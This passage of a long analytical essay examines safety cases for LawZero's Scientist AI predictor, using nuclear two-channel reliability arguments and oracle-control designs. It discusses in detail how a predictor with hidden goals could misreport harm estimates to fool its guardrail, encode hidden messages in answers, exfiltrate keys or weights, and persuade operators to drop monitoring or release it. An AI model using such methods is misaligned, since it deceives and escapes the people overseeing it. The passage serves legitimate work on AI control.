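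Guardrail adequacy and the neutral target matter mainly through their effect on R_shell. If the honest posterior were dangerous, most predictors that closely matched it would probably be dangerous too. R_shell could then be close to 1, and more accurate training would make the problem worse.

The argument therefore has a single leg that depends on all its premises, although they can partly compensate for each other. A very small R_shell can offset a fairly large C_bad because only their product matters. If the product is large, the theorem does not limit what a dangerous predictor could do.

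### Why the guardrail is not a separate fallback

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, places the guardrail in separate, auditable code. That code only compares two probabilities, and both come from the predictor whose answers it is checking, so the guardrail is not an independent fallback leg.

In the earlier example, an answer raises the odds of harm tenfold. An honest predictor reports odds of 1 to 10,000 without the answer and 1 to 1,000 with it, so the guardrail withholds the answer. A predictor with hidden goals could report 1 to 10,000 in both cases. The guardrail would then calculate no increase and release the answer, and an auditor who read its code would find nothing wrong. If the predictor has hidden goals, the guardrail's failure rate could be close to 1, in which case the guardrail would hardly reduce how confident the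 developer needs to be that the predictor is goal-free.

The guardrail makes dangerous predictors less likely to arise, but it offers little protection once one exists. Without it, a predictor could cause harm through accurate answers alone, for example by giving correct instructions for a dangerous experiment. To cause harm despite the guardrail, the predictor must also misjudge the harm, and training penalises such misjudgments. LawZero's argument requires training to give questions about harm at least a minimum share of the total weight.

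The penalty for lying can be small. If questions about harm carry 10% of the training weight and the predictor lies on one in a million of them, the lies carry only one ten-millionth of the total weight and barely affect the loss. Such a predictor could be in the same band as predictors with equally small but harmless errors, and the argument would again depend on R_shell.

The surrounding code has the same weakness wherever it relies on the predictor's harm estimates. For instance, when several forecasts would each make themselves true, the code may choose the one with the lowest estimated risk. The theorem covers only a single predictor, so it does not extend to the second instance of the Scientist AI that LawZero proposes as a filter. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the safety properties still hold when several predictors interact.

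A guardrail that took its estimates from a differently built system would be closer to a real fallback. *AI Safety* recommends something similar, with independent verification and operational controls around the Scientist AI.

### The limit result for readers who doubt the theorem

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument in Appendix A for readers who doubt that training leaves dangerous predictors rare. As computing power grows without limit, the predictor's answers approach the honest posterior, so its guarded deployment approaches that of an honest predictor. An honest predictor stays within the permitted risk by guardrail adequacy, so the system is safe in the limit of training, whatever the values of C_bad and R_shell.

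The authors call this argument a fallback because it removes the most contestable premise. In a safety case, however, a fallback leg should cover the case where the predictor has hidden goals, and this argument does not show that the system is safe then. A predictor that lies about harm is inaccurate, so the accuracy premise fails. The two arguments also share some premises, so a poor choice of prior or an inadequate guardrail would undermine both.

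The limit result also doesn't establish how much training is enough. Training of any real system stops at some finite point, and the worry is that the predictor could be dangerous at that point.

The accuracy argument also assumes only that noticeable errors become a vanishing share of the questions asked in deployment. If that share fell to one in a million, a system that answered a billion questions could still be wrong about 1,000 of them. Random errors would probably do little damage, but a predictor with hidden goals could concentrate its errors on the answers that served its plan.

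### Inner optimizers and latent knowledge

A natural objection is that an inner optimizer could form even though training never rewards one. LawZero replies that the source of a predictor's errors does not matter. A hidden planner, an ordinary approximation error and a mistaken theory about the world could each cause the harm only by producing the same kind of coordinated pattern, and the theorem counts every predictor with such a pattern.

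This is an advantage, because nobody has to define a goal or find one inside the network. But the reply does not settle the objection, because if inner optimizers are common among accurate networks, then R_shell or C_bad is large. Someone who expects training to produce inner optimizers will therefore reject one of the premises.

A related problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a system to report the information it represents internally. A predictor might represent a compound as toxic and still answer that it is safe. The design tries to reduce this risk by making the system give reasons in ordinary language and assign a probability to each.

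Suppose the system estimates a 60% chance that the compound blocks a liver enzyme, and an 80% chance of liver damage if it does. The overall risk of damage must then be at least 48%. If the system also estimates that risk at 1%, its estimates are inconsistent and training penalises it. A convincing false explanation would have to stay consistent across many such claims.

In the 2025 talk, Bengio described the resulting guarantee as one-sided. With enough data and computing power, the predictor might still leave out information, but people could trust its high-confidence statements. This suits a guardrail, which can withhold an answer unless the predictor is confident that the risk is low. For uncertain future events, he proposed asking whether the probability of harm lies in a given range, since that question has a definite answer.

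He acknowledged that this does not fully solve the problem. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named the possibility that the system's terms drift from their ordinary meanings, which he could not rule out. For example, "harm" might come to mean harm that people would notice. The predictor's answers could then be confident and consistent while the guardrail let unnoticed harm through.

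Bengio and colleagues respond in the 2026 paper that such drift is dangerous only if it lines up with a harmful plan, which they expect to be rare. They also concede that a network may contain representations it cannot put into words. They think the safety argument does not require a full solution to ELK, because a hidden process would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way. The argument therefore again depends on the two factors in the theorem.

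### Testing the premises

LawZero proposes training many predictors from different random starts, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band of loss would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

If *n* randomly chosen networks from a band contain no dangerous ones, the usual 95% upper limit on the dangerous fraction is about 3/*n*. Supporting a value of 1 in a billion would therefore take about 3 billion networks, each assessed over a whole deployment. R_shell also refers to networks with random weights, and hardly any of those predict well enough to fall into the low-loss bands that matter most. The authors suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics to sample such rare cases, but they expect certification to need either carefully calibrated sampling or a structural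 argument for why dangerous predictors are rare.

The full system is not yet available for such tests. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes it as still under development.

### What the argument leaves out

LawZero presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case does not cover misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, isolated honest mistakes, or someone deliberately choosing the data or the prior so that even honest answers lead to harm. It also excludes questions designed to trick the predictor, although LawZero expects the design to resist some of them.

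The designers can apply the theorem to any harmful event they choose, but a predictor that is safe with respect to one event may be dangerous with respect to another. If they specify only the copying of weights to an outside server, the bound does not cover a predictor persuading its operators to switch off their monitoring. Bengio and colleagues regard the choice of event as a very difficult normative question and do not try to resolve it.

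They also assume that withholding an answer is safe. That is reasonable when a researcher asks about a risky experiment and can wait. In a hospital that relies on the system to warn of drug overdoses, a withheld answer could cause a death, and the authors say such settings need a separate analysis.

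## Reactor protection systems and what a second leg or channel adds

LawZero's 2026 argument has a single leg. Nuclear engineers have long experience of adding a second, because they had to justify trusting software to shut down a reactor. They could not plausibly claim that such a large program was free of faults, and they could only show by testing that failures were fairly rare. British engineers therefore put a simpler shutdown system alongside the software, and the regulator asked for a second leg, or line of argument, about the software itself. A second argument can leave an assessor less confident than before, unlike a second shutdown system, which can only reduce the chance that the reactor fails to shut down.

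### The protection system at Sizewell B

The protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, England, shuts the reactor down when it detects a dangerous condition. Engineers call each occasion that requires a shutdown a demand, and they measure the system's reliability by its probability of failure on demand.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the system's two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down on its own. The primary channel's software is about 100,000 lines long, partly because it also tests the channel's hardware. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and it does not depend on software.

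The secondary channel also covers fewer faults. The minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the primary channel would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The design therefore relied on the software alone for the rarest faults.

Sizewell B's primary protection channel was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, give a limit of 1 in 10 million for the protection system as a whole. Even if engineers could simply multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, the secondary channel would have to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands to meet that limit. The proposed UK EPR, a later reactor, needed 1 in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini argue that requirements like these are often stricter than anyone can demonstrate before a system enters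 operation.

### Why the regulator wanted two legs

Testing can support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) says that 99% confidence requires 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. But that confidence depends on the simulated demands resembling the real ones. If the assessor is only 99% sure that they do, the total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. More testing of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%, but a different kind of evidence might.

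The UK regulator developed a "special case procedure" for software-based protection systems. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) explains how it applied to the primary channel. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, arguments of this type have one leg about the quality of the design process and another about direct evaluation of the finished system, including code analysis and operational testing. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

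The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses a procedure with two legs, described in its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The first, production excellence, covers how the developers built and tested the system. In the second, independent confidence building, a separate team examines the result. Inspectors should assume that a computer-based system will fail on about 3 demands in 10 unless the developer can justify a better figure. Even with a full justification, the best figure that ONR currently accepts for any single computer-based safety system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

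ONR inspectors expect both legs, so neither is sufficient on its own. The legs are also statistically dependent. If the separate team finds many faults, ONR takes this as evidence against the production process too.

ONR also wants diverse hardware. When the most important safety functions need more than one system, any computer-based system should be accompanied by one that is not. In its assessment of the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, ONR said a hard-wired protection system reinforces up-to-date good practice.

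### How much a second argument adds

Bloomfield and Littlewood treat a leg as a claim supported by evidence and assumptions, either of which may be weak. Suppose the evidence leaves 10% doubt even if the assumptions are true, and the assumptions have a 10% chance of being false. If false assumptions make the leg worthless, the total doubt is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1, or 19%, so the assessor has 81% confidence in the claim.

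A second leg of the same kind and strength can help when the first leg's assumptions are false, but only if its own are true. The gain therefore depends on how often both sets of assumptions are false together:

- If they are always false together, the probability of this is 10% and confidence stays at 81%.
- If the probability is 5%, confidence rises to 85.5%.
- If it is 1%, as it would be for independent assumptions, confidence rises to 89.1%.

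These figures cannot exceed 90%, because the calculation pessimistically assumes that two sound legs give no more confidence than one. Confidence can be higher if the second leg is of a different kind, such as a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong. The claim can then be false only if the specification is wrong and the testing leg has also misled the assessor. If these two events are independent, the doubt is 0.1 × 0.19, or 1.9%, and confidence is 98.1%.

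Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions behind two legs are independent in practice. Engineers who discovered that their tests did not resemble real operation might also wonder whether they had understood the plant well enough to write a correct specification. Two arguments that a predictor has no goals could have the same problem. Even if one relied on the training method and the other on inspecting the network, researchers with a mistaken idea of how goals form could misjudge both.

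Evidence from one leg can also affect the other. A single failure in testing refutes a proof that the software has no faults, and the argument then has only its testing leg.

### When a second leg lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a probability model of an argument with a testing leg and a verification leg. The claim is that the software fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. For the testing leg, engineers run the software on simulated demands and use a test oracle to decide whether each output is correct. For the verification leg, they check the program against its written specification. Littlewood and Wright concentrated on the ideal case, in which the software passes every test and the verification succeeds.

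The legs are connected because the specification and the oracle might both be wrong, perhaps through the same misunderstanding. The model also makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The simulated demands are perfectly representative of real ones.
- A faulty oracle never detects a failure.
- Any program passes verification against a faulty specification.
- Software with a correct specification is likely to be more reliable.

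Twelve adjustable numbers represent the assessor's beliefs, and how much the second leg helps depends heavily on them. In one example, either leg alone leaves a 12% doubt and both together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, although simply multiplying the doubts would give about 1.4%. In a less favourable example, verification alone leaves a 23% doubt, testing alone 20% and both together 19%.

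Another example shows how much shared mistakes matter. The specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, the verification is infallible if the specification is right, and the software passes 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is certain to be right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if it is certain to be wrong in those cases.

In some cases the second leg does harm. These are the assessor's confidence levels in two of Littlewood and Wright's examples:

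| Evidence | 10,006 tests | 19,921 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither leg | 80.01% | 59.13% |
| Verification only | 96.59% | 67.018% |
| Testing only | 99.9627% | 70.76% |
| Both legs | 96.71% | 67.025% |

In the example with 10,006 tests, each leg alone raises confidence, but adding verification to testing lowers it from 99.96% to 96.71%. Verification is more likely to succeed here if the specification is wrong. Only about 1 in 100 programs with a correct specification would pass, because few are perfect and the check rejects almost all the imperfect ones, while every program with a faulty specification would pass. A successful verification therefore raises the assessor's probability that the specification is faulty from about 0.04% to 3.7%, and a faulty specification makes unreliable software more likely.

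In the example with 19,921 tests, adding testing to verification raises confidence by less than 0.01 percentage points. As before, adding verification to testing lowers confidence.

Favourable evidence can lower confidence even in a single-leg argument. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the assessor starts to suspect that the oracle is missing failures. An assessor might reason similarly about a predictor with a perfect score on honesty tests, since a predictor with hidden goals could also get a perfect score if it recognised the tests.

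Littlewood and Wright show that an assessor cannot assume that more favourable evidence will increase confidence. They do not claim that real experts hold beliefs like those in their example. Some values look implausible, such as a prior confidence of 99.97% that the specification is correct, and the pessimistic assumption about faulty specifications may exaggerate the effect. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, François Claveau and Olivier Grenier (2019) used Bayesian models to reach a similar conclusion about evidence in general, that more varied evidence does not always confirm a hypothesis more strongly.

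### Second arguments and second channels

Littlewood and Wright found that the analogy between diverse arguments and diverse channels fails, although they had expected it to hold. A second channel gives the reactor another way to shut down, so if either channel can do it alone, the system is always at least as reliable on demand as the better of the two. A second argument changes only what the assessor believes about the reactor, and its evidence can raise doubts about the evidence already given.

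A second channel still has a drawback, because either channel can shut the reactor down when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby point out that an unnecessary action is only a nuisance in some systems but dangerous in others. A fallback for a predictor has a similar drawback if it withholds answers that people need.

Evidence from inside a predictor's network that the predictor has no goals would be a second argument. It might justify a lower value of *p*, the probability of hidden goals, but it would not restrain a predictor that had them. Running the predictor on an isolated computer would be a second channel. It might prevent harm even if the predictor had hidden goals, and so reduce *f*, the probability that the fallbacks fail in that case.

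### Why engineers cannot just multiply failure probabilities

Experiments have repeatedly found that separately developed programs do not fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail. Littlewood and Rushby therefore warn against multiplying the failure rates of two channels. If each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, both may fail together on more than 1 in a million.

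Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each of two channels fails on a tenth of these and on none of the others. Each channel then has an overall failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently on the difficult demands, both will fail on 1 in 100 of those, or 1 in 10,000 demands overall. Multiplying the channels' overall failure probabilities gives 1 in 1,000,000, which is a hundred times too low.

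To calculate the system's reliability, engineers would need to know how far the demands that are difficult for one channel are also difficult for the other, which is very hard to estimate. Diversity can still help a great deal. Littlewood and Rushby note that the diverse flight control systems on Airbus aircraft have apparently had no critical failure in many years of flight.

### A channel that might be perfect

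Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is safe. Channel A is complex, so engineers assume it will sometimes fail. Channel B is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning it would never fail on any demand. At Sizewell B, the software would be channel A and the hard-wired system would be channel B.

Let *a* be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *b* the probability that B is imperfect. The argument then goes as follows:

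1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. An imperfect B might still work on this demand. Littlewood and Rushby ignore that possibility and assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
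4. This equals *b* multiplied by the probability that A fails given that B is imperfect.
5. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. If we already know *a*, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing more about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The probability that A fails is therefore still *a*.
6. The probability of system failure is at most *a* × *b*.

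If channel A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and channel B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails, on average, on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. We can picture 100 reactors, each with its own version of channel B, one of which is imperfect. Ninety-nine of the reactors always shut down when they should. The other fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, so the average over all 100 is at most 1 in 100,000. An operator with only one reactor does not know which kind it is.

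Difficult demands do not invalidate this result, because step 3 already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Step 5 does not hold for two ordinary channels, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is difficult, which makes a failure of the other more likely.

The argument needs B to be perfect. A proof that B meets its specification is not enough, because B could still fail if the specification is wrong. The proof is evidence that the assessor can use to estimate *b*. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later studied a "quasi-perfect" channel, which has such a small probability of failure that it is practically equivalent to a perfect one.

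### Dependence in the assessor's beliefs

The derivation treats *a* and *b* as known, but an assessor has only estimates of them, and those estimates can be related even when the failures are not.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the engineers understood the plant. If they did, both channels are perfect. If they didn't, A fails on 1 in 100 demands and B has a 1 in 10 chance of being imperfect. Averaged over both cases, A's failure probability is still 1 in 1,000 and B's chance of imperfection is still 1 in 100. But the bound on the system's failure probability is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the product of those averages.

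Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such dependence is a possible flaw common to both channels, such as a shared component or a misunderstood requirement. They give this flaw its own probability, *C*, and assume that it disables both channels completely. The probability of system failure is then at most

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *a* × *b*,

where *a* and *b* are now the assessor's average estimates if there is no common flaw. This is the origin of the common-cause probability *c* in the safety argument for a predictor.

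They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and conservative value for *C*. With the same values of *a* and *b* as before, the total is about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both channels until *a* and *b* were each 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, improving the channels barely lowers the total unless engineers also reduce the chance of a common flaw.

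UK assessors deliberately limit how low a value anyone can claim for this term. Littlewood and Rushby report a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems. An assessor who kept to that limit could not accept, for any two-channel system, the failure probability of 1 in 10 million that Littlewood and Strigini give for Sizewell B.

A common flaw can disable both a system and its backup. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever it rated as healthier. Both had known faults, and the one in use could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer suppressed that unit's alarms unless both fuel computers had failed.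 Pump control and the backup warning both failed because the aircraft's systems counted a computer as healthy even though it could not command the pumps. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

Bev Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo proposed another way to handle dependence, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that *a* is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that *b* is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million, however the two doubts are related. The overall probability of failure can still be much higher than 1 in 100 million. It would be about 5% if both channels were useless in the same 5% of cases.

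### What carries over to a predictor

Littlewood and Rushby wrote about reactors and aircraft, so applying their result to a predictor is an inference. Goal-freeness resembles perfection because a goal-free predictor never causes harm through hidden goals, whatever question it is asked. A fallback such as human review resembles channel A because it will probably fail sometimes. So *p* corresponds to *b* and *f* to *a*, and *p* × *f* has the same form as their bound.

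The main difference is in step 5. In a reactor, a fault in the hard-wired channel involves no attempt to make the software fail, so an engineer can measure *a* on representative demands. A predictor with hidden goals might try to defeat the fallback, which would make the fallback more likely to fail, so a developer has to estimate *f* for a predictor that has such goals.

The number of demands also differs. A reactor rarely needs an emergency shutdown, but a predictor may answer millions of questions. If a fallback misses 1 in 1,000 harmful answers, and its misses are independent, a predictor that produces 1,000 harmful answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The developer therefore needs a value of *f* for the whole deployment. Perfection avoids this problem. One reason *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives for estimating the probability of perfection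 is the need to assess a system's chance of never failing in its lifetime.

A developer also can't reuse the nuclear industry's numbers. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *b* between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but only for a simple channel that engineers have analysed exhaustively. A predictor is the most complex part of its system, and nobody can yet formally verify that a large neural network has no goals.

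It may therefore be better to reverse the roles and look for possible perfection in the fallback. Suppose the only connection out of the computer is a simple circuit that can transmit one number per question. If the circuit has no flaw, the predictor cannot send anything else. If it has a flaw, step 3 already assumes that the fallback fails whenever it matters. The developer then has to estimate the probability that a flaw exists, which does not depend on how much the predictor searches for one. A human reviewer could not play this role, since nobody would claim that a reviewer never makes mistakes.

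Littlewood and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement for aircraft, in which a simple, formally verified monitor checks a complex system. They would have the monitor check conditions that matter for the safety of the whole aircraft, such as the amount of fuel in each tank, because the detailed requirements for individual components often contain mistakes. Likewise, a perfect circuit for a predictor would control only what passes through it, and a permitted number could still mislead the person who reads it.

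## Oracles with a short list of permitted answers

A circuit that passes one number per question limits what a predictor can send, but this prevents harm only if every permitted number is safe. Researchers studied this kind of restriction in the 2010s as a way to control oracles, which are AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reviewed methods of controlling oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even limiting an AI to answering questions presents considerable challenges.

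*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that a skilled oracle on a perfectly sealed computer might still use its answers to trick or bribe its operators into releasing it. The paper proposes two designs to prevent this. A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a list that people have checked in advance. A counterfactual oracle can write anything, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads the answer. Of the two, only the low-bandwidth oracle is a candidate for a fallback leg, because the list restricts the system whatever its goals are, while the counterfactual design only changes the system's incentives.

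### Designing for an oracle that wants to escape

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one message it could write would lead to its release. An unrestricted oracle will then always write such a message. They make these pessimistic assumptions because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

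The low-bandwidth design prevents the oracle from sending the dangerous message by restricting it to a short list of answers. In the most extreme version, people ask the oracle a single question and it can answer only yes or no. The oracle would still choose the message that frees it if it could, but that message is not on the list. The argument therefore works even if *p*, the probability of hidden goals, is 1.

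Longer lists allow more useful questions. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward runs from 1 for the best performer down to 0 for the worst.

They also suggest making the list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting everything shorter. This is much weaker than checking each answer, because the whole argument depends on an estimate of how little text a superintelligence would need to do harm.

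### What the list has to guarantee

The list is sufficient by itself only if every permitted answer is safe. A developer can test this by imagining that an enemy chooses the answer. Suppose a foundation asks an oracle which of 1,024 research proposals to fund, after reviewers have confirmed that all of them are harmless. At worst, an oracle with hidden goals would pick the most useless proposal and the foundation would waste a grant, which is tolerable.

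However, reviewers make mistakes, and an oracle with hidden goals would look for them. Suppose each proposal has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic despite the review. If a proposal's danger were unrelated to its merit, an honest oracle would pick a catastrophic one about 1 time in 100,000. An oracle searching for a catastrophic proposal would find one whenever the list contained any, and for a list of 1,024 proposals the chance of that is up to about 1%. Therefore *f*, the probability that the fallback fails given hidden goals, is up to about 1% rather than 0.001%. Cutting the list to 32 proposals would lower that upper limit to about 0.03%.

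The same list can be safe for one question and dangerous for another. A list of bank names is harmless if the question is which bank has the most branches, but if the question is which bank will fail this week, publishing the answer could cause the failure. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise that this problem arises because people always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer. They recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would score best if the oracle gave none still scores best once it has answered. They consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. So the reviewers have to check each answer together with the question and how people will act on the answer.

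Developers also have to check sequences of answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine developers who trust any message of up to 5 bits, which means any one of 32 answers, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers. The developers could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the remaining 5. Each half would be on the approved list, but nobody has approved the 1,024 messages that the halves can form together. Ten answers from a list of 32 can form more than 10¹⁵ sequences, far too many to review.

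Part of Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to make the reward episodic, so that the oracle's only goal is the reward for its next answer and it has no reason to plan across several. A predictor with a hidden goal that extends over months would not meet this requirement, so the low-bandwidth argument still depends on the system's motivation at this point.

The other part of the remedy is more robust. If people verify each answer before they ask the next question, and each question has only one right answer, the oracle can't build up a message across its answers without making errors that they would notice. But people can then ask only questions whose answers they can check themselves. For other questions, the developer could instead limit how many people ask. Two questions with 32 permitted answers each produce 1,024 possible sequences, which a team of reviewers could work through.

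### How much a list can carry

The maximum amount of information in one answer, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted answers. An answer from a list of 1,024 carries at most 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A probability rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, and carries at most about 6.7 bits.

| Permitted answers | Number | Bits per answer | Total for 10,000 answers |
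|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 1.25 kilobytes |
| Whole percentages | 101 | 6.7 | 8.3 kilobytes |
| A list of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 12.5 kilobytes |
| Hundredths of a percent | 10,001 | 13.3 | 16.6 kilobytes |

Developers can round a predictor's answers as a precaution. Reporting 27% instead of 27.46% halves the information each answer can carry, and few users would miss the extra digits.

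These totals are upper limits. A predictor could reach them only if it used every permitted answer equally often and someone or something outside decoded the result. Users would soon notice if the estimated risk for similar compounds jumped between 2% and 90%. If the predictor could only choose between two neighbouring percentages without arousing suspicion, each answer would carry 1 bit of a hidden message, and 10,000 answers would carry 1.25 kilobytes.

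A limit of about 8 kilobytes a day rules out some kinds of harm. If the predictor's weights took up a terabyte, it would need about 330,000 years to copy them to another computer through rounded percentages. But 8 kilobytes is about 1,400 words of plain text, enough for detailed instructions, and a 128-bit encryption key would fit into 20 answers.

So the total matters for harms that require a lot of information to get out, but it doesn't limit harms for which the people or machines outside already have nearly everything they need.

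### A one-bit answer that releases a harmful action

Even a one-bit answer can allow serious harm. Fornasiere and colleagues give examples of questions that the Scientist AI might answer as a guardrail for other systems, such as whether running some source code would pose a security risk. The answer is yes or no, so this is the extreme form of the low-bandwidth oracle. Suppose a coding agent submits a one-megabyte program that would disable a hospital's network. If the guardrail wrongly approves the program, its one-bit answer allows about 8 million bits of harmful code to run.

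The number of bits in the answer therefore doesn't measure the possible harm. The agent supplied the harmful content, and the guardrail only had to let it through. A shorter list wouldn't help, because an oracle with only one permitted answer conveys no information.

The guardrail also fails the requirement that every permitted answer be safe. Whether the answer "safe" is harmless depends on the program being judged, so a developer could approve that answer in advance only if every program the agent might submit were harmless, and then the guardrail would be unnecessary. This problem remains even if the guardrail's software is perfectly secure, and it is worse when the predictor's own estimates determine the verdict.

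Bengio and colleagues restrict LawZero's safety argument to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction, so it doesn't fill this gap. Like the argument from low bandwidth, it is weakest where one wrong answer can cause a disaster.

A guardrail's one-bit answer could be safe if other controls have to approve every action first, the guardrail can only add a refusal, and refusals do no harm. A false "safe" then leads to the same outcome as having no guardrail. This holds only as long as nobody relaxes the other controls because they trust the guardrail, which would be natural after a year without incidents.

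### Explanations and persuasion

Developers rarely want only a number, and the Scientist AI would also explain its answers. These explanations are free text, so they don't come from a short list of permitted answers. If the predictor could choose between two equally natural words at 30 places in a 300-word explanation, there would be 2³⁰ possible versions, or about a billion, even with everything else fixed.

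Text can also persuade its readers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well current AI systems do this. They ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change in a control group that had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

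The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. They beat randomly recruited members of the public by 8.2 percentage points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

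In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The most relevant result for output bandwidth is that the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as theirs. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the restriction, the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the volume of claims explains much of the AI's advantage.

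Limiting text therefore reduces persuasion, but a limit of about 50 words per message is not nearly enough for a fallback leg. The slowed AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by 9.7 points more than the control conversation did. A developer also cannot count on readers to filter out bad explanations. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

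These numbers may not apply directly to a predictor, because the researchers told the AI systems to persuade, the participants were survey volunteers, and nobody tried to talk an operator into loosening a safety control. A trained operator who expected manipulation might be harder to persuade. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring for safety than for politics, because an operator who approves a dangerous experiment only has to stay persuaded until it starts.

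Explanations may justify a lower value of *p* in a safety argument if they make hidden preferences easier to find, as Fornasiere and colleagues expect, but they raise *f* because they give a predictor with hidden goals a much better way to influence people. One compromise is to show only the number to the people who act on an answer and send the explanation to auditors who cannot release anything. Another is to have the predictor choose three reasons from a list of 50 that people wrote in advance. This allows 19,600 combinations, or about 14 bits, and reviewers could at least read all 50 reasons.

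### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design allows answers of any length but tries to make manipulation pointless. With a small probability, an "erasure event" occurs, in which software hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward, and the software shuts it down before anyone reads its answer.

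Suppose the question is what profit a company will make. Let *F* be the actual profit and *o* the oracle's answer. If an erasure occurs, the reward is −(*F* − *o*)², so larger errors cost more. Otherwise it is zero. The expected reward is then

−(probability of erasure) × (average of (*F* − *o*)² when nobody reads the answer).

An unread answer cannot change the profit, so the oracle can improve its reward only by choosing a better *o*. The best *o* is the expected profit if nobody reads the answer. If that profit is equally likely to be £4 million or £8 million, the best answer is £6 million. The oracle would gain nothing by causing a scandal that ruins the company, because its answer could cause one only if people read it, and it gets no reward when they do.

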